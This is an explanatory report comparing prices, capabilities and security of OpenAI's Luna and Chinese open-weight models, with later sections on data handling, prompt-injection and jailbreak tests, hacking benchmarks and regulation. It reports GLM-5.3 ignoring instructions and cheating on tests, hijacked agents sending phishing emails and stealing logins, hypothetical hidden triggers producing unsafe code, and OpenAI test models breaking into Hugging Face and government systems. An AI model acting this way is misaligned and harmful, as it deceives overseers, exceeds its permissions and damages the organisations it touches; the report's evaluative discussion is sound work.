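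Hosts outside China charged the full price. Doubleword's *GLM-5.3-Flash* listed the model at Z.ai's undiscounted rates in August, and Cloudflare lists the same three rates. At those rates Luna is cheaper for cached input, so which model is cheaper overall depends on the job. The table uses the same four jobs as the earlier comparison with GLM-5.3.

| Work (price per million tokens) | Luna | GLM-5.3-Flash, list price | GLM-5.3-Flash, launch offer |
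|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mix | $0.174 | $0.101 | $0.051 |
| Sorting unrelated emails | $0.232 | $0.156 | $0.078 |
| Writing long reports from short notes | $0.882 | $0.383 | $0.192 |
| Long job by an AI agent | $0.039 | $0.040 | $0.020 |

At list price, GLM-5.3-Flash costs 42 percent less than Luna in the standard mix and less than half as much for writing reports. The long agent job costs practically the same on either model, because 95 percent of its tokens are cached input.

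Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore sell the model without the security review that Z.ai requires for GLM-5.3.

### GLM-5.3-Flash's score and cost per task

Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3-Flash a score of 57 on version 4.1.1 of its index, at $0.09 per task, according to Qubrid. Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, gives the same score at $0.045 per task. Z.ai's cost is lower because it used the half-price launch rates.

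Luna scored 52 on that version at an estimated 4 to 6 cents per task. During the launch offer, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash cost about the same per task and scored five points higher. At list price it cost roughly one and a half to two times as much as Luna per task, even though most of its tokens were cheaper. Its higher price for cached input probably explains part of the difference, because half the index is agent tasks. It may also have used more tokens.

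Luna still offered the cheapest attempt to a company buying from a host at list price, but its advantage was far smaller than the 12 to 16 times it had over GLM-5.3. OpenAI had no model close to GLM-5.3-Flash's price at the same quality. Sol (high) matched its score of 57 but cost $0.43 per task, nearly five times as much.

### What makes GLM-5.3-Flash cheap to run

GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion for each token, compared with 753 billion and 40 billion for GLM-5.3. Each token therefore takes less than half as much computation, and at one byte per parameter the weights fit on two B300s instead of three.

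The model also reduces the computation needed for long conversations by adding linear attention to the sparse attention that GLM-5.3 uses. Linear attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary, which the model updates at every token. The summary loses detail, so GLM-5.3-Flash still uses sparse attention to read the most relevant tokens exactly. It merges the index entries for every four earlier tokens into one, which reduces the computation needed to select the relevant tokens.

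According to Z.ai, each layer of GLM-5.3-Flash needs a third of the attention computation of a GLM-5.3 layer and stores 4.44 times less data. GLM-5.3-Flash also has fewer layers, 45 instead of 78, so the stored data for a whole conversation should be about 7.7 times smaller (4.44 × 78/45). A host can then keep many more conversations in memory at once, which allows larger batches and cheaper caching.

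Smaller size alone would not explain a price nine times lower. The savings on long conversations probably account for much of the rest of the difference, and Z.ai may take a bigger margin on its flagship.

Z.ai serves the model on tens of thousands of Chinese chips. It says better software tripled their performance and brought the cost per token to about the level of mainstream Nvidia GPUs. An agent running on GLM-5.3 helped write the code, much as Sol did at OpenAI.

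GLM-5.3-Flash generated about 50 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis's tests, slower than the median of 67 for comparable models, Eden AI reported. Luna generated 110 per second in September. Having few active parameters reduces computation, but the speed each customer gets also depends on the chips and on how many requests the host batches together. Z.ai says its Chinese chips are short of memory and memory bandwidth, a shortage that affects text generation more than other kinds of work.

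The wait is longest on agent tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* listed the model at 42.7 minutes per task on 1 December, compared with a median of 13.8 minutes, using version 5.0.2 of the index. At 52 tokens per second, the model would produce about 133,000 output tokens in that time, which cost less than 7 cents. The whole task cost $0.58, so input made up nearly 90 percent of the cost.

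### DeepSeek before and after the talk

DeepSeek released V4 Flash 0731 one day after OpenAI cut Luna's price, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. DeepSeek charges very little for cached input. Willison described an Artificial Analysis chart in which V4 Flash 0731 scored 50 at about $0.028 per task. Luna scored 52 and cost somewhat more.

Doubleword, a hosting company, offered the clearest exception to the broad version of Friar's claim. Its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* listed August prices of $0.09 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $0.18 for output. In the standard mix, that is 5 cents per million tokens, less than a third of Luna's price. The cached input price matches Luna's only because of rounding, since Doubleword sets it at a fifth of the input price, or 1.8 cents. No mix of tokens would have made Luna cheaper. But Doubleword mainly sells batch processing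 and warns that real-time capacity is limited, so a company running a chat service might not have been able to use the offer.

DeepSeek had raised its own prices in August, according to DeepakNess' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*. Yotta Labs (2026) gives V4 Flash's final peak prices as $0.44 for input and $1.32 for output. If off-peak prices were half that, the standard mix cost about 11 cents off-peak and 23 cents at peak when Friar spoke, compared with 17 cents for Luna. The $0.028 per task figure predates the increase. Doubleword did not have to raise its prices when DeepSeek did, because the weights were public.

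DeepSeek replaced the model on 10 September, two days after the talk, with V4.1 Flash. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists these prices:

| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output | Standard mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.092 |
| Peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.184 |

Peak hours run from 9 am to noon and from 2 pm to 6 pm on weekdays in Beijing. In September, those hours fell between 9 pm and 6 am in New York, so an American company working normal office hours always paid the lower price. A company in Paris paid the peak price from 8 am until noon.

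Off-peak, V4.1 Flash was cheaper than Luna for every kind of token. At peak it cost 6 percent more in the standard mix, but its cached input still cost less than a third as much as Luna's. The model's more compact cache helps explain its low price for cached input.

V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Flash. Its weights are available under the MIT licence, but in practice a host needs a server with eight GPUs to run it, while V4 Flash ran on two. In October, Yotta Labs was still selling V4 Flash, which DeepSeek had retired, and had not yet added V4.1 Flash. Friar could not have taken V4.1 Flash into account because it was not yet public on 8 September.

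### Chinese models that cost more than Luna

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is an expensive Chinese model. It tied with GLM-5.3 at 60 on version 4.1.1 but cost $0.84 per task, so comparing Luna with it instead of GLM-5.3 would have made Luna look even cheaper.

| Model | Release or price date, 2026 | Standard mix | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | August | $0.05 at Doubleword | 50 | $0.03 before DeepSeek's increase |
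| Luna (max) | 30 July | $0.17 | 52 | $0.04 to $0.06 (estimate) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (max) | 26 August | $0.10 | 57 | $0.09 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | August | $0.90 | 60 | $0.68 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | – | 60 | $0.84 |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were not unusual. On the chart Willison described, other Chinese models that scored no higher than V4 Flash 0731, among them MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, cost about ten times as much per task, which would be roughly 28 cents, several times Luna's cost. In early September, Luna was cheaper than most Chinese models. The exceptions were recent models that their developers had designed to be cheap, which a company looking for a low price would consider first.

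### What GPT-6 Luna changed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on 22 September at $0.10 for input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. OpenAI again credited better caching and inference, and a spokesperson said the prices were permanent (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*).

Huxiu reported that Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Luna about level with its predecessor overall, with gains on some tests and losses on others. Cost per task at max effort, apparently measured on version 4.3 of the index, fell from $0.18 to $0.07, although output rose from 41,000 to 51,000 tokens.

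Those figures give some support to OpenAI's explanation. The cost of output per task fell from about 4.9 cents to 2.6, and the rest of the cost was input, at 13 cents for the old model and about 4.4 for the new one. The cost of input per task therefore fell by about two thirds, while input prices only halved. A higher rate of cache reuse would explain the difference, but so would taking fewer steps.

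OpenAI also reported progress that the index doesn't show. On its internal test of factual accuracy, GPT-6 Luna at higher effort matched GPT-5.6 Sol for about a hundredth of the cost, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026).

GPT-6 Luna reversed the price comparison with GLM-5.3-Flash. Luna's list price is lower for input and cached input and the same for output. Luna also became cheaper than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for many jobs, but not all.

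| Work (price per million tokens) | GPT-6 Luna | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mix | $0.077 | $0.101 | $0.092 | $0.184 |
| Sorting unrelated emails | $0.111 | $0.156 | $0.158 | $0.316 |
| Writing long reports from short notes | $0.371 | $0.383 | $0.450 | $0.901 |
| Long job by an AI agent | $0.019 | $0.040 | $0.015 | $0.030 |

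DeepSeek remains cheaper for the agent job off-peak because its cached input costs less than a third of GPT-6 Luna's. If a company's other tokens are two parts uncached input to one part output, DeepSeek is cheaper off-peak when cached input exceeds about 90 percent of all tokens, and at peak when it exceeds about 99 percent.

Some models were still cheaper than GPT-6 Luna for at least some jobs. Franzen's price table for 22 September lists MiMo-V2.6-Flash, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. With nothing cached, it costs less than GPT-6 Luna unless a job has more than 5.5 input tokens for each output token. Doubleword's August price for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 was also lower than GPT-6 Luna's in the standard mix, at 5 cents compared with 7.7 cents. The cheapest entry in Franzen's table is an American model, a "Contributor" version of Meta's Muse Spark,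 at $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output.

The September cuts also did not close the gap at GLM-5.3-Flash's level of quality. GPT-6 Sol scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and cost 47 percent less per task at max effort. If the saving at high effort was similar, OpenAI's price for a score of 57 fell from 43 cents to about 23 cents, still two and a half times what GLM-5.3-Flash cost at list price.

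DeepSeek's model was probably stronger than GPT-6 Luna too. On DeepSWE v1.1, which tests software engineering in real code, V4.1 Flash scored 74.2 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Luna at 66.6 and even GPT-6 Sol at 68.8, according to Huxiu. Altman had said after the launch that cost per completed task was what mattered and that nothing on the market could match Sol and Luna. That may be true of many jobs, but a company with hard programming work could reasonably pay DeepSeek's slightly higher token price for fewer failures.

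The new Luna widened the price gap for the two models in Friar's original example. In the standard mix, GLM-5.3 at Z.ai's price cost 5.2 times as much as the old Luna and 11.7 times as much as the new one.

### Prices from the talk to December

Within two weeks of the talk, buyers faced a different price for the cheapest model from each of the three developers.

| Date, 2026 | Change | Standard mix afterwards |
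|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Z.ai's launch offer on GLM-5.3-Flash ends | $0.101, up from $0.051 |
| 10 September | DeepSeek replaces V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash | $0.092 off-peak, down from about $0.115 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Luna | $0.077, down from $0.174 |

Prices then settled. GLM-5.3-Flash still cost $0.15 and $0.50 on 1 December, when 22 hosts offered it, and Z.ai had kept its flagship price for GLM-5.4. DeepSeek's prices for V4.1 Flash were unchanged on 19 October, according to Yotta Labs.

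OpenAI released newer models in the tiers above Luna, but it does not appear to have released a GPT-6.2 Luna by early December. *GPT-6.1 Terra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the middle-tier model, released on 26 October, at $1 for input and $5 for output. GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November at $2 and $10, the same prices as GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

OpenAI charges 5 percent of the input price for cached input on both newer models, compared with 10 percent on GPT-6 Luna. If a future Luna kept the $0.10 input price and got the same discount, its cached input would cost 0.5 cents per million tokens. That would be below DeepSeek's peak price of 0.6 cents but above its off-peak price of 0.3 cents.

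### How quickly a price claim goes out of date

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is 19 percent a month, or a halving roughly every three months. If one model stays at the same price, the time it takes for others of a given quality to catch up with it is

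months = 12 × ln(price gap) / ln(13)

| Price gap | Time to close |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 months |
| 5.2 times (Luna and GLM-5.3, standard mix) | 7.7 months |
| 12 to 16 times (Luna and GLM-5.3, per task) | 12 to 13 months |

At this rate, by about the autumn of 2027 some model as good as GLM-5.3 should cost as little per task as Luna did in September 2026. The rate is an average, and costs can fall much faster in individual cases. In Epoch AI's own example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and fell to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate of 13-fold a year.

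Prices also move in jumps. With GPT-6 Luna, the cost of a task fell by 61 percent in one day, about as much as it would fall in four and a half months at the average rate. A rival that cost half as much per task as Luna on 21 September would have been more expensive than Luna the next morning.

The estimate describes the cheapest way to reach a given score. This may require switching to a new model, and the prices of existing models need not fall. Z.ai had not lowered GLM-5.3's price by late November. Friar's comparison of two named models was therefore safer than the headlines about Chinese models in general, because one new release from any Chinese developer could make those headlines wrong.

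## What companies weigh besides price

A company that only sends a model text and reads the replies can switch to a cheaper one within days. Switching takes longer when the model handles customers' records or runs as an agent with access to the company's email. The company then also has to decide who should control the model and where company data may go, and assess how much harm a manipulated agent could do.

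### What open weights allow

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to review more than 17,000 actions, according to *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security* (Constantin, 2026). The American models could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to a Reuters report cited in *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). Because it ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, Hugging Face also did not have to send evidence of the attack to another company.

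Open weights also let a company fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. OpenAI's documentation lists fine-tuning as unsupported for Luna. An insurer with 50,000 past claims could fine-tune GLM-5.3-Flash to sort new claims the way its staff do. With Luna, it would have to put instructions and examples in every prompt. Including 5,000 cached tokens of examples would cost only $100 per million requests. But all 50,000 claims wouldn't fit in a prompt, since at 500 tokens each they come to 25 million tokens, and Luna accepts at most 922,000.

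A downloaded model stays the same until the company running it changes it, which suits a bank that has to test a system before using it. OpenAI's documentation lists only one snapshot, or fixed version, of Luna, so customers have no older version to return to if OpenAI changes or retires the model. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash in September, but Yotta Labs could still sell it in October because the weights were public.

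Governments can also interrupt the supply of a closed model. The Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable off the market for most of June over security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). A government could order hosts to stop selling GLM-5.3 too, but a company running its own copy on its own machines could keep using the model unless the order also banned its use.

Companies that don't want to run their own machines still get some of this freedom, because they can move GLM-5.3 from one host to another. Luna is available only from OpenAI and the cloud companies that resell it.

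Running a model themselves gives companies full control, but it is expensive. At the rental price Zhou reported, eight B300s cost about $52,500 a month, whether or not they are in use. In September, that would have bought 58 billion tokens of GLM-5.3 from most hosts, or 302 billion tokens of Luna, in the standard mix. At those prices, few companies would run GLM-5.3 themselves to save money.

### What OpenAI provides in return

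A company that uses Luna has no machines to rent, repair or keep busy. OpenAI lets customers at the highest usage tier send Luna up to 180 million tokens a minute. A company running GLM-5 itself would need roughly 1,900 GPUs to process that many at the speed SemiAnalysis measured. New Luna customers start with a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee capacity up to either limit.

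OpenAI runs tools that let Luna search the web, search a company's files, run code, and control a computer, and it charges separately for some of them. A company that uses GLM-5.3 has to build these tools or buy them elsewhere. However, an agent built around OpenAI's tools takes more work to move to another model.

OpenAI makes and runs Luna, so one company is responsible when something goes wrong. A cloud platform hosting GLM-5.3 can repair its own servers but may not be able to correct the model's behaviour, because it did not train the model. A company that hosts GLM-5.3 itself also becomes responsible for filtering harmful requests and watching for misuse.

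### Where the data goes

People debating the security of Chinese models often confuse three separate questions: who receives the data, whether the developer trained hidden or biased behaviour into the model, and how easily outsiders can manipulate it.

When a company uses GLM-5.3 through an American host, its prompts go to that host. Z.ai, the model's developer, receives them only if the company buys from Z.ai instead or the host passes them on. The model's weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data anywhere by themselves. A separate program, such as vLLM, loads the weights and produces the text, and the operator of the machine controls that program's connections.

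The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for evaluating AI models, tested a Z.ai model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warned that tests on Z.ai's service or another host's might give different results, so a buyer should test the service it intends to use.

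GLM-5.3's licence lets a seller relay requests to another host, possibly in another country, so the seller's nationality doesn't guarantee where the data ends up, and the buyer has to ask who runs the machines. Luna's customers also send their data to an outside company, either OpenAI or a cloud provider. A hospital that must keep its records on its own premises could use GLM-5.3 but not Luna.

### Hidden and biased behaviour

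A company can keep its data in-house and still not know what the developer trained the model to do. A developer could, for example, train a model to write safe code except when the prompt names a particular company. Testers would probably miss this unless they happened to use that name, and nobody can yet read the weights of a large model well enough to rule it out.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's abilities, resistance to attack and safeguards, but did not test for hidden triggers, so its results neither support nor dispel the suspicion that the model has them. Luna's customers can't rule out hidden behaviour either, and they can't inspect its weights. They have to trust OpenAI, which is at least subject to American courts.

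Political bias is easier to measure. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI later asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking a larger set of questions in four languages. The model's answers matched the party's talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and even less often in Spanish and Arabic.

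These results matter a lot to a company that summarises Chinese-language news but very little to one that sorts invoices in English. They may not apply to GLM-5.3, which comes from a different developer. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include this test.

GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by Irregular, an AI security research firm, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) and Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model trained to pass tests may learn to cheat by taking shortcuts, even if nobody intended it to. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai looked for such shortcuts during training and tried to prevent them. Whatever the cause, a company could suffer if an agent ignored an instruction not to touch certain files.

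### Resistance to manipulation

The most serious risk for a company that runs agents is usually hijacking. An attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. Jailbreaking, where a user tries to get the model to do something it should refuse, matters more to a company that offers a chatbot to the public.

DeepSeek's models did badly at resisting hijacking and jailbreaking in CAISI's 2025 tests. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the models, were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

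GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI gave it simulated email, calendar entries and documents with attacks hidden in them. The test covered 12 combinations of four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, CAISI selected the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks in a trial round, then used it in the real test. None of the attacks in the real test hijacked GLM-5.2.

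CAISI then used an automated system to keep improving an attack against each model. The attack took more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed American ones. This is probably the more useful test because real attackers can also adapt their methods, but it covers only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

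These comparisons partly reflect how each model was run. CAISI tested the closed American models with the filters their developers apply to the public versions, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A host or customer could add filters to GLM-5.2 and narrow the gap.

GLM-5.3 may also behave differently from GLM-5.2, because Z.ai trained it further. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., September 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so an outside test would be more convincing. None of these evaluations included Luna, so they don't show how well OpenAI's cheapest model resists hijacking.

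### The dispute over GLM-5.3's hacking skills

In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model's hacking skills and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also let selected security partners examine the model first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI governance, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly said it was delaying the release of a model's weights for safety reasons (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

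Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws but did not expect it to become so much better at exploiting them. The company argued that the same skills help defenders, and that an open world also needs open defenses.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August with a post that linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. He warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A two-week delay does little to reduce this risk, because anyone can download the weights after release and train away the refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

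ExploitBench gives a rough measure of the open models' progress. It has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and scores more for building a more powerful attack.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | US government |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | British and US governments |
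| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | US government |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | US government |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | US government |

Small differences in scores mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in another government test. But GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score and came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

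*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested in August that the alarm might be greater than the threat, based on earlier tests of Kimi K3. In those tests, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

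Later tests of GLM-5.3 itself weaken that reassurance. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. It still trailed the leading closed models by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 (UK AISI).

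Simulations also leave out some of what makes real attacks difficult. The network that Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Brockman's warning is a reason to worry about the release of such models but a poor reason to buy Luna, because avoiding GLM-5.3 does not protect a company from criminals who use it. The company's security team may also want the model to find flaws before attackers do.

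### Friar's warning in Dublin

At the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Friar urged companies adopting Chinese models to consider the "safety and security elements," Bloomberg reported. Friar added, "We think you want to be on more Western models on the cyber front."

The phrase "on the cyber front" is ambiguous. Constantin took the remark as a warning that any business using cheap Chinese models runs a cybersecurity risk. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) took it as advice to prefer Western models for cybersecurity work.

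The narrower advice has mixed support. In Z.ai's own tests, Sol was much better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws. But when Hugging Face needed help defending against a real attack, the commercial tools refused because of their safeguards.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a reply the next day. It quoted Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, and reported an expert's view that no one can judge a model's security from its developer's country alone. The expert argued that it matters more how a company deploys the model, isolates its data, limits access and manages security. The expert also said there was too little evidence to assume that Western models are inherently safer.

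The evidence on data favours this reply. A company that runs one of Z.ai's Chinese models on its own servers sends Z.ai no data, but using an American model hosted by someone else means sending data to that host. Access controls also limit the damage if an agent is hijacked. An agent that can only draft emails is much less dangerous than one that can send them and make payments.

But access controls do not make a model harder to hijack. CAISI found that models differed greatly in how well they resisted hijacking, and the closed American ones did best. That gives some support to Friar's broader warning, at least for companies whose agents read text from strangers. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 also differed widely in the same tests, so "Chinese" is too broad a category for choosing a model.

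Global Times and Constantin both pointed to OpenAI's own security failures. Besides the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models got into the systems of four Australian government agencies, and one model took internal files and login details from a Medicare statistics service. The Hugging Face breach came from an internal evaluation, and the Medicare breach involved a test model. Luna was not serving a customer in either case, so the incidents are better evidence about how OpenAI contains its experiments than about the product it sells. They still make it harder to argue that choosing a Western developer guarantees safety.

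Everyone in this argument has something to gain. OpenAI competes with Chinese models and hopes to make money from cybersecurity, although Friar said in Dublin that AI companies should be "selling solutions" instead of "selling fear". Global Times has a political interest in defending Chinese technology. CAISI is not entirely detached either. When it published the DeepSeek results, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's tests are still more useful than either side's general claims because CAISI published the test designs and numbers.

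### Legal restrictions

Private companies in the United States could still use Chinese open-weight models in late 2026. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the government was considering a ban on open-weight AI in August. But Amazon began selling GLM-5.3 in October, and several other American hosts still offered it at the end of November, which would have been unlikely under a general ban.

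The US Commerce Department added Zhipu, as Z.ai was then known, to its Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts American exports to the company, including advanced chips, but does not prohibit American companies from downloading Z.ai's models.

In Europe, the main legal question is how a company handles personal data. Italy's data protection regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of users' data. That order concerned DeepSeek's own service. A European company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines avoids sending data to China, but must still follow European data protection law.

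Governments have placed tighter limits on their own use of Chinese models, mostly in rules that name DeepSeek. In early 2025 Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices, and Texas banned its app from state devices. The US defence policy act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and restricts contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. A defence contractor that wants to run GLM-5.3, even on its own servers, would need to check whether Z.ai's place on the Entity List brings the model under similar restrictions.

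## Which models companies are buying

Companies bought more of both Luna and Chinese open-weight models in 2026. Use of Luna rose about tenfold after OpenAI cut its price, and the Chinese models' share of tokens on some services rose from a small fraction to more than half. Most of the money still went to closed American models, and many companies used several models at once.

### OpenAI's business customers

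Friar told the Goldman Sachs conference that OpenAI's enterprise revenue, from sales to organisations, rose 32 percent from June to July, Hu reported. Total annualised revenue, usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, rose 20 percent. Enterprise and consumer business were roughly equal by the middle of the year, a balance OpenAI had aimed to reach by December.

If consumer and enterprise revenue were exactly equal in June, consumer revenue grew by only about 8 percent in July, and enterprise customers brought in 55 percent of that month's revenue. Luna's price cut explains almost none of this growth, because OpenAI made it on 30 July. The release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, at the original prices, is a more likely contributor.

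### What tenfold use does to revenue

Friar said the price cut had helped drive the tenfold rise in Luna's use. If "use" means tokens and the mix of tokens stayed the same, OpenAI sold ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price, so its revenue from Luna about doubled.

Serving costs also rise with volume. The table subtracts the cost of running the model from Luna revenue of $100 before the cut and $200 after it. The last column uses the 30 percent saving implied by the two efficiency figures OpenAI published in July.

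| Serving cost before the cut | Profit before | Profit after, same cost per token | Profit after, cost per token 30% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $90 | $100 | $130 |
| $15 | $85 | $50 | $95 |
| $20 | $80 | $0 | $60 |
| $30 | $70 | −$100 | −$10 |

With the 30 percent saving, OpenAI makes more from Luna than before only if serving it originally cost less than about 17 percent of the price, and that cost is not public. The extra cost would also be lower if the new requests ran on idle chips that OpenAI was already paying for.

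The mix of tokens matters almost as much. If Luna's original customers kept the standard mix but all the added use came from long agent jobs, whose tokens are mostly cached input, revenue would fall by about 40 percent despite the tenfold rise in tokens.

Some of the added use may have brought in no revenue. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, it also reduced the credits Luna consumes in Codex and ChatGPT Work, but left subscription prices and quotas unchanged, so subscribers could use more Luna for the same monthly fee. Other customers may have switched from Terra, which costs ten times as much per token, in which case OpenAI would earn 90 percent less on each token they now use Luna for.

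The starting point for measuring the price cut's effect is also unclear, because Luna had been on sale for only three weeks before the cut and its use was probably still growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 tripled its daily volume on one service within about two weeks of its release without a price cut.

### Chinese models' share of tokens and spending

The best public evidence on Chinese models comes from gateways, services that let developers send each request to their choice of many companies' models. Vercel, an American company, publishes monthly figures from its AI Gateway. The table combines figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) with the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

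| Month, 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

heise online (2026) reported in October that the share of tokens had passed 70 percent. At least in the July figures, "open-weight" means Chinese, because Vercel counted only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai.

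The gap between the two columns comes from price. Vaughan-Nichols calculated that closed models' tokens cost 7.8 times as much as open-weight models' on average in August. For most of the spring, token use of Chinese models grew, but spending on them rose little. Open-weight spending grew in July, and nearly all of the growth came from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

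Vercel estimates spending from each developer's list price, so its figures ignore discounts and price differences between hosts. They also mix large companies with small ones. DeepSeek gained most in consumer-facing work, such as personal assistants. In June, open-weight models processed 29 percent of tokens, but only about one in eight enterprise customers used any of them in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

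Token counts can also rise without new customers. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor because developers gave it long agent jobs.

Chinese models are even more prominent on OpenRouter, another gateway. Eight of its ten most-used models in August had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But the data scientist Woolf points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) that developers go to OpenRouter largely for open-weight models. Its rankings also don't count Luna usage that companies buy directly from OpenAI. The investor Tunguz concludes that open models are still only a fraction of all inference.

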